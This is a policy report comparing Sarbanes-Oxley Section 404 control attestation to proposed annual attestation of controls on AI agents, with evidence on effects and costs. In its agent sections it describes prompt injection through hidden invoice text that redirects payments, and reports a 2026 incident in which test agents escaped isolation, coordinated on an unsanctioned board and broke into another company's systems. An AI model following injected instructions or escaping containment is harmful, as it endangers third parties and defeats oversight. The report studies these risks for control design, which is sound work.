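# Financial reporting control regimes as a model for mandatory oversight of AI agents

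## What Section 404 requires and what the same duty for AI agents would mean

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a United States law, requires the managers of public companies to assess each year whether the procedures behind their accounts work. The outside auditors of larger companies must also give their own opinion. Since 2023, accounting firms and researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. The proposal matters most for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction at each step.

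### The scandals and the Act

Enron, a Houston energy trader, kept debts off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships it had set up, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. The telecommunications company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had booked about $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which turned losses into reported profits. The audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved both companies' accounts. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the failures of that period hurt thousands of shareholders and employees, among others.

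Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that oversees auditors under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 404(a), each annual report must state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and must include management's assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Under Section 404(b), the firm that audits the accounts must "attest to, and report on" that assessment as part of the same engagement. Smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from the auditor requirement. According to the law professor Georgiev (2026), a 2026 SEC proposal would make exemption the default for about 81 percent of the domestic companies that the SEC analysed.

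Management assesses internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes ICFR as the controls that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules. One example is a monthly comparison of the company's ledger with its bank statement. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence but not certainty, so a control can miss one case in a year and still count as effective.

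A company needs criteria to judge whether its controls are effective. US companies use a framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations. The framework divides internal control into five components.

| COSO component | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Integrity, competence and oversight at the top | The board's audit committee questions the finance chief in private |
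| Risk assessment | Working out what could make the accounts wrong | The finance team notices that a new branch pays suppliers in cash |
| Control activities | The specific checks | A second person approves every large payment |
| Information and communication | Getting the right facts to the people who need them | The approver sees the contract and the invoice as well as the amount |
| Monitoring | Checking that the other controls still work | Internal auditors look each quarter for payments without an approval |

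### One control, from clerk to inspector

A manufacturer might have a rule that when one employee enters a payment above $50,000, another must approve it. Without the rule, a clerk could invent a supplier and pay it, and the accounts would show an expense for goods that never arrived.

Management first writes down the control's threshold, who may approve a payment, what the approver must look at, and the setting in the payment software that holds the money until approval. Staff then test the control, for instance by drawing forty large payments from the year and checking each for a valid approval. At year end, management weighs this result with the results for its other controls and publishes its conclusion in the annual report. The chief executive and finance chief also personally certify the report under other sections of the Act.

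The auditor then has to reach an independent conclusion, using the same criteria as management. The audit standard in force, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, directs auditors to work from the top down. They start with the accounts, ask "what could go wrong?" with each important one, and test the controls that address those risks. They don't need to test a control whose failure could not materially distort the accounts. They may rely partly on work by the company's internal auditors, but less so as the risk associated with a control rises.

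If payment approval is on the list, the auditor will usually follow one payment from the order to the ledger, questioning staff along the way. This "walkthrough" is normally enough to judge design effectiveness, which is whether the control would work if competent people followed it. If the software lets one person both enter and approve a payment, the design is ineffective, however careful the staff are. Operating effectiveness is whether people actually followed the control and it worked. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing this from weakest to strongest evidence: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own, so the auditor might inspect a sample of approvals and then try to release a test payment without approval.

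Suppose the tests turn something up. The law and the audit standard sort flaws by what they could let through:

- A deficiency is any flaw in the design or operation of a control that could keep staff from preventing or catching an error in time. Two approvals that went missing while a manager was on leave would be one.
- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough for those who oversee the company's reporting to hear about it. A small subsidiary that skipped second approval for half a year might be a case.
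- A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement, an error big enough to matter to investors, will go unprevented or undetected. If any clerk at headquarters can approve his own entries, and no later check would catch a large false one, the manufacturer probably has a material weakness.

The third category can apply even if nobody has stolen anything, because severity depends on what the flaw makes reasonably possible. The auditor also has to consider compensating controls. If a company's approval rule has broken down, a monthly bank reconciliation can keep the flaw out of the third category, provided it is precise enough to catch a false payment of material size.

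If an auditor finds even one material weakness, it must give an adverse opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting. This opinion is separate from the one on the accounts, so a company can publish correct accounts and still receive an adverse opinion on its controls. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

The PCAOB is the last step in the chain. According to GAO, it registers audit firms, writes their standards, inspects them, and investigates and punishes violations. Its inspectors examine the auditor's work, not the manufacturer's. They could review the file on this audit and ask whether a sample of approvals and one blocked test payment were enough evidence. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget. Only the second approver looks at every large payment. Everyone later in the chain checks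 whether the people before them did their work, and most investors will read only the auditor's opinion.

### AI agents and the controls on them

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, connected to software tools. The model receives a goal and produces a request, such as to look up an invoice. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then produces the next request, until the task is finished or something interrupts it. An agent with access to a payment system can send a payment instruction itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. Often one company, the developer, has trained the model, and another, the deployer, has put the agent to work.

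When a model can use tools, its mistakes have real-world effects. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a paper on agents that handle money, makes this point about both ordinary model errors and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an invoice could contain hidden text telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details. As a reason to put controls outside the model, the paper cites AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which untrusted content from tools hijacked realistic agents.

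For an agent that pays suppliers, a deployer might use these:

- Permissions settle which tools and data the agent can reach. It can read invoices and prepare payments, but it cannot add a supplier.
- Spending limits cap each payment and each day's total. The payment software enforces them, so they hold whatever the model produces.
- Human approval holds back a risky step, such as any payment above $50,000, until a person agrees.
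- Monitoring means that a person or another program watches the agent's actions for odd patterns, such as ten payments in an hour to a new account.
- Logs record each request and result, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened.
- Shutdown lets an operator stop the agent in the middle of a task and cancel its credentials.

Auditors call a control preventive if it stops an error from occurring and detective if it finds one that has already occurred. Permissions, limits and approval are preventive, and logs are detective. Monitoring and shutdown could be either, depending on whether they work fast enough to stop the agent before it makes an error.

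All of these depend on the company knowing which agent did what. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* treats an agent that can move an asset as an actor in the control environment that needs a lasting identifier, a registered purpose, a separate identity for each running copy, secure custody of its signing keys, and checks that it does not hold two duties that should be separate. Separating duties may be harder than it looks. Second approval works among people because two colleagues seldom share the same blind spot or dishonest plan, but two copies of one model might well share a blind spot, and a hidden instruction that misleads the first could also mislead the second.

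The paper also separates limits on what a model may do from evidence that the model is fit for its job. Section 404 has a rough parallel, since the auditor must consider whether the person performing a control is competent. The gap between limits and fitness is wider for agents. An examiner could confirm that a spending cap always holds without learning whether the model reads invoices correctly.

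### The proposal and its supporters

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public 34 questions about how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), published in March 2024, reports more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations. Its chapter *Financial Assurance* (2024) collects commenters' ideas for borrowing from the oversight of company accounts. One idea was to require public companies active in AI to assess their internal controls over AI risk management, documentation and disclosure each year, and to have auditors attest to the assessment. Commenters also suggested a board like the PCAOB to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on their conflicts of interest.

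PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, was among the strongest supporters of the analogy. In its comment to NTIA, it called financial reporting the "gold standard" and said it offered a "valuable skeleton and helpful scaffolding" for AI accountability. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* quotes PwC's proposal that management assert compliance with a standard for trustworthy AI and that a third party provide assurance on that assertion. These steps parallel management's assessment under Section 404(a) and the auditor's attestation under Section 404(b). But PwC cautioned that without a generally accepted body of standards, readers cannot tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the result gives.

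The Center for Audit Quality (2023), the auditors' trade body, went further in its letter to the agency. It named both subsections as the model and recommended public company auditors for the work, citing their independence rules, training and experience in judging controls. It credited Section 404 with more reliable accounts and greater market confidence, and expected similar benefits for AI. Auditors would be paid for this work, so the letter is better evidence that the profession wants it than that the model would transfer. The Center also conceded that an engagement might be impossible without AI safety standards, because auditors need suitable criteria to measure against.

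Other commenters were less keen because they doubted that independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria, preferred voluntary codes, or expected checklists and "audit-washing", the use of a weak audit to make a system look safer than it is. NTIA did not recommend the annual attestation. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems as needed, and accepted that this requirement might have to wait in some cases because the AI auditing industry was immature.

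Two 2026 papers return to the analogy. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* compares AI developers, who report on their own safety tests without outside verification, with the companies whose accounting failures led to the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* matches system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results, to financial statements, and safety and security measures to internal controls. It also draws warnings from the history of financial auditing, including auditors' dependence on large clients and PCAOB findings of box-checking that risks missing systemic problems.

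The duty for agents would be narrower and more concrete than the one in the comments to NTIA. A company would list its agents and the controls on them, test those controls, and publish a conclusion. An independent examiner would then test the controls and give an opinion, which this report calls agent control attestation. US law has no such general duty. If an agent prepared the manufacturer's payments, for example, the examiner might ask whether the cap and the approval step would stop a bad payment and whether they worked all year.

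### Checking a record and controlling an action

A company usually has time to correct a false accounting entry before anyone relies on it. If a clerk books a false expense in March and a reconciliation exposes it in November, the annual report can still be right. The company can also correct its accounts after publication by restating them, though this does not repay investors who traded on the wrong figures.

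ICFR depends on that interval. Its definition in *AS 2201* covers the company's assets as well as its books. The controls must give reasonable assurance that the company will prevent, or detect in time, any unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the financial statements. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because a manufacturer that discovers a theft soon enough to record the loss has kept its accounts reliable even though the money is gone.

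An agent may leave no such interval. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment meant to be isolated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts a follow-up investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had traded over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Complete logs would help investigators afterwards, but they could not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's systems. To do that, OpenAI needed isolation that held or someone able to stop the agents in time.

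The financial model may still work for AI agents, because auditors under Section 404 already test preventive controls, including controls on actions, such as second approval of a payment. In the manufacturer's case, a good reconciliation could make up for a broken approval rule because it was enough to catch the error later. But later detection is not enough when an agent can delete a database or send money that cannot be recovered. An examiner who accepted monthly log reviews in place of a working approval step would provide little assurance that such harm would be prevented.

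Financial reporting has a second safeguard that AI agents lack. A company's auditor tests the figures directly as well as the controls, however sound the controls appear, and a misstatement found this way is evidence that a control failed. Agents have no equivalent annual statement for an auditor to test. A system card describes a model and its tests, not what a deployer's agents did last year. Logs could fill part of the gap if they were complete and the agents could not alter them.

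*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion. It argues that human institutions have dealt with consequential actions by requiring independent evidence at the point of action, without trying to govern the actor's reasoning. In its design, an AI agent declares what it intends to do. Several independent parties then sign cryptographic statements that the real-world preconditions hold, for instance that the goods arrived and the bank details belong to the supplier. The system ties those statements to that one transaction, applies fixed rules to decide whether it may proceed, and keeps a record that reveals tampering.

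In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, "attestation" means evidence about one action before it happens, whereas under Section 404 it means an opinion on a whole system of controls as of a date. A yearly examiner could test whether the checks at the point of action exist, whether agents can get round them, and whether they blocked what they should have. But the yearly opinion cannot replace those checks, and somebody has to decide where to put them, because a $40 refund and the deletion of a customer database may each reach the software as a single request. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* leaves open which actions deserve this treatment and what evidence each should need, and treats both as questions of judgement and accountability more than of technology.

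## Judging whether attestation changed how companies behave

Company accounts became more reliable after 2002. The Center for Audit Quality credits Section 404, but its effect is much harder to show than the improvement itself. The best evidence comes from a few studies that used delays and exemptions in the law, and most of those cover small companies.

### The improvement after 2002

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many of the trends it reports look favourable. Auditors gave adverse opinions on controls to 16.9 percent of the companies that needed an attestation in 2005 and to 2.4 percent in 2010. Restatements rose steeply after the Act and then fell as steeply. Fewer companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts by adjusting their figures. The share of exposed corporate frauds that auditors uncovered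 rose from 6 to 24 percent.

Other changes could explain all of this. Stock exchanges tightened their governance rules in the same years, and the SEC got a bigger budget and pursued larger companies. After Enron collapsed, investors would probably have read accounts more closely whatever the law. Any effect of the Act itself could have come from PCAOB inspections or executives' certifications rather than Section 404. Because the Act applied to every large company at once, researchers had no comparable unaffected group. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that reporting quality seemed to have risen but that "research on causal attribution is weak".

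Research on investment shows that a before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading. Two studies found that American companies invested less after the Act than British or Canadian ones did, consistent with warnings that it would make managers timid. Albuquerque and Zhu then compared small American companies that had to comply with Section 404 with others that did not. Investment fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the decline had begun in 1999 or earlier. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018), a later account of this work, rejects the idea that Section 404 reduced investment or risk-taking. The favourable trends also need to be tested by comparing companies that had to comply with companies that did not.

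### Companies on either side of $75 million

When Section 404 took effect in 2004, the SEC let domestic companies delay compliance if their public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) was under $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A company with a float of $74 million and one with $76 million are much alike, yet only the larger had to comply. Most features of a company change gradually with size, so if one jumps at exactly $75 million, the rule is the most likely cause.

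Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, the researcher fits an equation like this:

outcome = a + τ × D + f(float) + error

Here D is 1 for companies at or above $75 million and 0 for the rest. The smooth curve f(float) represents the ordinary effect of company size, and τ is the height of the jump at $75 million.

Iliev examined accruals, among other outcomes. Accruals are earnings minus the cash from operations. A company that reports $10 million of earnings and takes in $7 million of cash has accruals of $3 million, perhaps because some customers have yet to pay. Researchers estimate how much of this is normal for such a company and call the rest discretionary, since it may reflect managers' choices. If the normal amount is $2 million, the remaining $1 million might come from an optimistic guess about how many customers will pay.

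In 2004, companies just above the line had significantly lower accruals, and lower discretionary accruals, than companies just below it. Iliev read this as more conservative reporting. Compliance raised audit fees by 86 percent, or roughly $528,000 for an average company in the sample, which had a market value of about $135 million. Small companies' share prices rose when the SEC extended their deadline, and Iliev concluded that compliance on balance lowered their market value.

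This is good evidence that Section 404 changed how some companies reported, but several things limit it:

- Domestic companies below the line escaped management's own assessment in 2004 as well as the auditor's attestation. The jump therefore measures both duties together. Iliev also used a separate delay for foreign companies under $700 million, which covered the auditor's attestation and so comes closer to isolating it.
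- The estimates describe small companies in the first year, under an audit standard that the PCAOB replaced with a lighter one in 2007. They may not hold for the larger companies that make up most of those subject to the Act.
- The two groups may have differed in more than the rule, because some companies near the line pushed down their own market value to stay exempt, according to *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*.

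Conservative accounts are not necessarily accurate, since a company that understates its profit also misinforms investors. Altamuro and Beatty (2010), whose work Coates and Srinivasan review, studied American banks that had to report on their internal controls under rules from 1992. After the rules took effect, the banks' provisions for bad loans tracked their actual losses more closely, but their earnings became less conservative. The companies Iliev studied became more conservative, so conservatism is a doubtful measure of accounting quality.

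The fall in market value reflects only what investors expected companies to gain or lose, and leaves out benefits to everyone else. Share prices would probably leave out more of the benefits of overseeing AI agents. If a deployer's agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the deployer. A duty that prevented such harm could be worth having even if it lowered the deployer's share price.

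Foreign companies listed in the United States did not have to comply until after 2006, which gave researchers a second test. Arping and Sautner (2013) compared European companies with American listings to similar foreign companies without American listings. Once the first group had to comply, analysts' forecasts of its earnings became more accurate and differed less from one another. The improvement was larger than at the comparison companies, which suggests that outsiders could learn more from the accounts.

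### After a company admits a weakness

Coates and Srinivasan point out that Section 404 lets a company keep a control system with significant weaknesses as long as it discloses them. The law relies on investors, lenders and the threat of lawsuits to put pressure on companies that disclose weaknesses. There is some evidence that investors and lenders do this. Companies that report weaknesses pay more to borrow and to raise equity. Costello and Wittenberg-Moerman (2011) found that lenders also change the loan terms for these companies, relying less on reported figures and more on collateral and credit ratings.

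Companies with weak controls also tend to have worse internal information. Feng, Li and McVay (2009) found that managers at these companies issue less precise forecasts, probably because they rely on internal figures with errors that weak controls failed to correct. For example, if a warehouse overcounts its stock every month, the sales plan will include goods that do not exist.

Cheng, Dhaliwal and Zhang (2013) found that companies invested more efficiently after fixing their control weaknesses, meaning that they came closer to spending about as much as their opportunities justified. Bad internal figures can lead a company to spend too much by making a poor project look profitable, or too little by hiding a good one.

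Neither result shows that controls caused the difference, although the evidence on repairs is somewhat stronger. A badly run company may have poor controls and poor forecasts for the same underlying reason, so fixing the controls alone would not improve the forecasts. Comparing a company before and after it repairs its controls accounts for whatever stays constant about the company, but not for other changes made at the same time. Companies that fix weaknesses also tend to replace managers and directors and hire better-qualified finance chiefs. A new finance chief might fix the stock count and cancel a bad factory project in the same month, and a researcher could easily conclude that the better stock count led to the cancellation.

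Auditors may matter most when a company is correcting weaknesses in its controls. PRI, an investor network that opposes the SEC's 2026 plan to exempt more companies, cites research that found the strongest benefits among smaller companies that corrected weaknesses with an auditor's sign-off. The citation comes from an advocate's letter, but the finding is compatible with Iliev's result. If a minority of small companies had serious hidden weaknesses, those companies could gain a great deal from an audit of their controls, while the average small company paid for one it did not need.

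It is doubtful that disclosing problems with AI agents would put the same outside pressure on companies as disclosing problems with their financial reporting. A bank that lends to a manufacturer loses money if the manufacturer's accounts are false, so it has a reason to react to a bad report on them. The same bank may lose nothing if the manufacturer's agent corrupts a supplier's database. Disclosure would probably work better for harms to the deployer or its customers than for harms to anyone else.

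### Restatements at exempt and attested companies

Restatements seem to offer a simpler test of whether accounts were reliable. GAO gives SEC figures for the share of companies that materially restated their accounts for each year from 2014 to 2016.

| Type of company | Auditor attestation | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filers (mostly under $75 million of float) | Exempt | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
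| Accelerated filers ($75 million to $700 million) | Required | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Large accelerated filers ($700 million or more) | Required | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies (recently listed, with revenue under a set limit) | Exempt | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Size and age probably explain more of the table than attestation does. The two exempt groups differ from each other by 1.5 percentage points and the two attested groups by 1.2, while ordinary small companies and mid-sized attested ones differ by only 0.2. Emerging growth companies are generally young, and a young company may have a small finance team, new software and a business that changes every quarter. Large companies can afford specialists and have had years to find the faults in their systems. A critic of attestation could cite the first two rows, where exempt companies restated slightly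 less often than attested ones, and a supporter could cite the last two, but both would be comparing companies that differ in much more than their auditor's duties.

The restatement rate also depends on how hard people look for errors, so closer auditing can raise it even as the accounts improve. Coates and Srinivasan report that researchers mostly attribute the surge in restatements just after the Act to greater vigilance. The low rate for exempt small companies could therefore mean that they made few errors or that they missed some.

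More recent data have a similar problem. In 2021 exempt companies made up 49 percent of filers and issued 77 percent of all restatements, so they restated about three and a half times as often as other companies. But special purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money to buy a private business, accounted for 60 percent of those restatements. Their corrections are little evidence of whether an ordinary manufacturer needs an auditor to test its controls. Exempt companies still issued 62 percent of restatements in 2023.

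GAO also sampled 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and management cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 percent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 companies with an attestation (59 percent). GAO warns that the sample does not represent all companies. It also contains only companies that restated, so it cannot show how often weak controls lead to a restatement. A company that has just admitted its accounts were wrong would also find it hard to claim that its controls worked. A 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, which GAO cites, found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements, and auditors often revise a favourable opinion only after the problem is public.

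### What later exemptions add

Comparing changes over time avoids some of the problems caused by differences in company size and age. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* uses difference in differences, which here means comparing the change in reporting quality at companies large enough to need an attestation with the change at smaller, exempt ones. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. Reporting quality worsened significantly at the exempt companies but not at the others, and the result held when the attested group was limited to its smaller companies. The comparison would still mislead if something else had hurt the smallest companies in those years.

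Evidence from a more recent exemption, however, suggests that attestation made little difference. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from attestation if they also met a size test. The Federal Register's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which sets out the SEC's current proposal, describes a study of the exemption's effects. Many of these companies stopped buying attestations, but the researchers found no significant difference between them and companies still required to obtain attestations in the material weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of financial reporting.

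The 2020 release of companies from attestation is a direct test of removing it, since managers still had to make their own assessment. It should count for a good deal in judging the duty today, but it is weaker evidence of what attestation did at the start. The SEC notes that auditors have had years of practice since the early studies, and that they must now consider a client's controls in an ordinary audit even when they give no opinion on them. Both changes could have reduced what a separate attestation adds. Controls that a company built under the old duty may also remain for some years after it ends. The SEC expects any effect of its new proposal to appear gradually for this reason, and the same may have been true of the 2020 release.

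Introducing attestation may have improved reporting even if removing it later did little harm. A deployer setting up its first controls over agents is more like a company in 2004 than one in 2020, so the early evidence is more relevant to agents despite its age. But it isolates the effect of attestation less clearly than the later evidence does, because it combines management's assessment with the auditor's opinion.

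Coates and Srinivasan urge policymakers to design rules so that researchers can measure their effects. Iliev could produce an estimate only because the SEC had given small companies a delay, which it did not grant to help researchers. A legislator introducing agent control attestation could deliberately stagger the start among similar companies. All of them, covered or not, would need to report agent incidents in the same form, beginning at least a year before the first attestation. If only the covered companies reported, they would seem to have more incidents because nobody was counting incidents at the others.

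### Moving the problem to where nobody tests

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a change in behaviour if researchers look only at what the auditor tests. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, compared two ways managers can make profits look better, using data on 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. In accrual-based earnings management, managers adjust estimates in the accounts, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay. In real earnings management, they change how the business operates to reach a profit target.

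A factory can raise its reported profit by making more than it sells. Suppose it has $1 million of fixed costs and sells 100,000 units a year. If it makes 100,000 units, each carries $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 125,000, each carries $8, so the company deducts only $800,000 of fixed costs from the same sales, and reported profit rises by $200,000. The other $200,000 is recorded as inventory, as part of the value of the 25,000 unsold units. The accounting is correct, but the company has wasted money on materials and storage. Managers can also raise reported profit by cutting research or advertising that would have paid off later.

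Cohen and colleagues measured accrual-based earnings management by predicting each company's normal accruals from its change in revenue and its plant and equipment, using other companies in the same industry and year. They treated the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary. They measured real earnings management by looking for unusual levels of production cost, discretionary spending and operating cash flow. Accrual-based management rose steadily until 2002 and then dropped, while real earnings management, which had been declining, rose. They saw the same shift among the companies with most reason to manipulate earnings, those that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's earnings or met analysts' forecasts.

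Their explanation is that an unusual accounting estimate is more likely to draw an auditor's or regulator's attention than a decision about prices or production. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), 80 percent of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value.

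In a simple model of this mechanism, a manager must find $10 million of extra profit through accounting adjustments (a), real business decisions (r) or both, so a + r = 10. Each method gets harder the more the manager uses it, with difficulty c₁a² for accounting and c₂r² for real decisions. The manager minimizes total difficulty by setting a = 10 × c₂ / (c₁ + c₂). If c₁ and c₂ are equal, $5 million comes from each method. If an auditor's scrutiny then triples c₁, the profit from accounting adjustments falls to $2.5 million and the profit from real decisions rises to $7.5 million. An observer who measures only the accounting would see manipulation halve, although the total has not changed. Shareholders may be worse off, because real decisions use up money. The shift is smaller if scrutiny persuades the manager to miss the profit target, so the audit's effect also depends on how much pressure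 there is to meet that target.

The historical evidence for substitution is less clear than the model. Cohen and colleagues compared all companies before and after the Act, with no comparison group of exempt companies. Their later period begins in 2002, two years before the first attestations under Section 404, so the scandals or the Act's other provisions could have started the shift. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts part of the finding. It reports that companies reduced real earnings management after the reforms and kept it down, while accrual-based management, which auditors could see, fell at first and later returned to its old level. By that account, managers did not switch methods. Substitution is still a real risk that a designer should plan for, but the evidence does not show how much of it Section 404 caused.

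No company has yet worked under an attestation duty for AI agents, so any equivalent behavior has to be inferred. Suppose the duty covers only agents that can release money themselves, as the manufacturer's payment agent can. An examiner tests the agent's daily spending limit and the approval step for large payments. The payments team has to clear invoices quickly, and every payment held for approval slows it down. The team could quietly weaken the approval step, but the examiner would probably notice. A safer way to save time is to have a clerk release the payments the agent prepares, so that the duty no longer covers the agent.

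The agent still reads each invoice, picks the bank account and fills in the amount. The clerk releases several hundred payments a day from a list and rarely opens an invoice. On paper the company no longer has an agent that the duty covers, and its logs record a person releasing every payment. An invoice with hidden instructions could still redirect the money. It might do more damage than before, because the spending limit applied to the agent's credentials and the clerk's may have none.

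A regulator could detect this by having companies count the payments that agents draft and the payments they release, and record how long each draft waits for a person. If released payments fell after the duty began while drafted ones rose and the typical wait shrank to a few seconds, the company would probably have moved the risk without reducing it. Companies would have to start counting before the duty began. Cohen and colleagues could look for a shift in 2002 because they had data on both kinds of manipulation for the fifteen years before it.

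## Estimating what compliance would cost

A regulator needs a cost estimate before a requirement takes effect. The SEC's estimate for Section 404 was far too low. Costs fell as companies gained practice and after the PCAOB rewrote its audit standard. Attestation still seems to add about $200,000 a year to the audit fees of a typical newly covered company, and most companies spend more than that on their own control work.

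### The 2003 forecast and the first bills

When the SEC (2003) adopted its rules on management's assessment, it expected the average company to need 383 hours of work a year and $34,300 of outside help. It estimated the total cost at about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. After the first year, Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of corporate finance executives, asked 217 companies what they had spent. Accounting Today's *FEI Survey* reports an average of $4.36 million, which is 48 times the SEC's forecast.

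The SEC's error was smaller than that ratio suggests, because the two figures measure different things. FEI's companies had average revenue of $5 billion, while the SEC was averaging over companies of every size. The SEC also averaged over three years and assumed that the work would fall by 75 percent after the first. On that assumption, the first year alone would cost twice the average:

first-year cost × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = $91,000, so first-year cost = $182,000

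The SEC also left the auditor's attestation out of its estimate, because the Act required the attestation and the PCAOB would write the standard for it. That omission can't explain the whole gap, because FEI's companies spent $1.34 million on internal work alone, more than seven times the implied first-year figure. Company size can't explain the whole gap either, since the small companies that Iliev studied paid their auditors about $528,000 extra.

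Eight commenters warned the SEC that its draft estimate was too low, and one of them, Intel, thought it was too low by a factor of at least 100. The SEC raised the estimate, but few of the critics had given their own figures, and none of those figures would fit companies of all sizes. Companies also forecast their own costs poorly. FERF, FEI's research foundation, records that their average estimate rose from $1.93 million in January 2004 to $3.14 million that July, when no company had yet been through a controls audit.

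### From AS 2 to AS 5

Part of the first-year cost came from Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), the PCAOB's first standard for these audits, adopted in 2004. AS 2 required auditors to evaluate how management had made its assessment as well as test the controls themselves. The auditors' own work had to provide the principal evidence for the opinion, which limited how far they could rely on the company's internal auditors. They had to gather new evidence each year, so a control that had worked for three years got much the same testing as a new one. At a company with many sites, the auditor had to cover a large portion of its operations.

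Together, these rules made it hard for auditors to justify leaving out any control, even though none of the rules required them to test trivial ones. Auditors had also just seen Arthur Andersen collapse and now faced inspectors who could ask why a test was missing, so they had reason to protect themselves with extra tests, which their clients paid for.

Suppose a manufacturer has thirty small warehouses, each with about 3 percent of its stock. Under AS 2, an auditor might test the counting procedure at twenty of them to cover a large portion of the stock. An error at one warehouse would be too small to distort the accounts, and though an error common to all thirty could distort them, a monthly head-office check of stock against purchases and sales might catch it. Testing that check well and visiting a few warehouses would give nearly the same assurance for much less work.

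The PCAOB wrote this approach into its rules in 2007 with Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), which it later renumbered AS 2201. According to GAO, the board aimed to match the SEC's new guidance for managers and remove procedures it considered unnecessary. Auditors no longer had to evaluate management's process. They could use what they had learned in earlier years, rely more on other people's work, and choose which sites to test by risk instead of coverage. The PCAOB and the SEC's staff had already urged auditors to use the top-down method in guidance of May 2005, while AS 2 was in force. The SEC changed what it expected of management in June 2007, through its *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) and guidance that let managers concentrate their testing on the larger risks.

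### How much the new standard saved

SEC staff economists (2009) surveyed finance executives in December 2008 and January 2009 about costs before and after these changes. Companies that needed both a management assessment and an attestation reported the following.

| Cost per company | Before the 2007 changes | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, mean | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | −19% |
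| Total, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | −13% |
| Audit fees for controls, mean | $821,000 | $652,000 | −21% |
| Outside vendors, mean | $438,000 | $311,000 | −29% |

The new standard probably didn't cause all of this decline, because costs were already falling. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) reported that FEI's average dropped to $3.8 million for 2005, and FEI put it at $2.9 million for 2006. In total, the average fell by a third while AS 2 was still in force. Companies had already documented their procedures and did not have to do so again. For 2007, FEI (2008) reported an average of $1.7 million, though the companies that answered varied from year to year.

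Two details suggest that the standard did matter. In 2006, companies' own costs fell but auditors' fees hardly moved, as one would expect if AS 2 was keeping the auditors' workload up. The SEC's economists also found that companies in their second year of attestation paid significantly less after the changes than second-year companies had paid before them. Among first-time companies, the fall in average cost was not statistically significant. That is discouraging for a duty on AI agents, since every company would be new to it at the start.

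Costs fell less for small companies. Among those with a public float below $75 million, the mean cost went from $769,000 to $690,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

The survey also helps in deciding whether to require an outside opinion on management's assessment. Executives estimated that this attestation cost about as much as the assessment itself, so it roughly doubled the bill. Companies spent mostly on staff time and outside vendors for the assessment, and mostly on audit fees for the attestation. Seventy-three percent of respondents thought Section 404 had improved their controls, but most of those who answered an optional question on the trade-off thought it cost more than it was worth. Executives at larger companies were more favourable.

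### What attestation costs now

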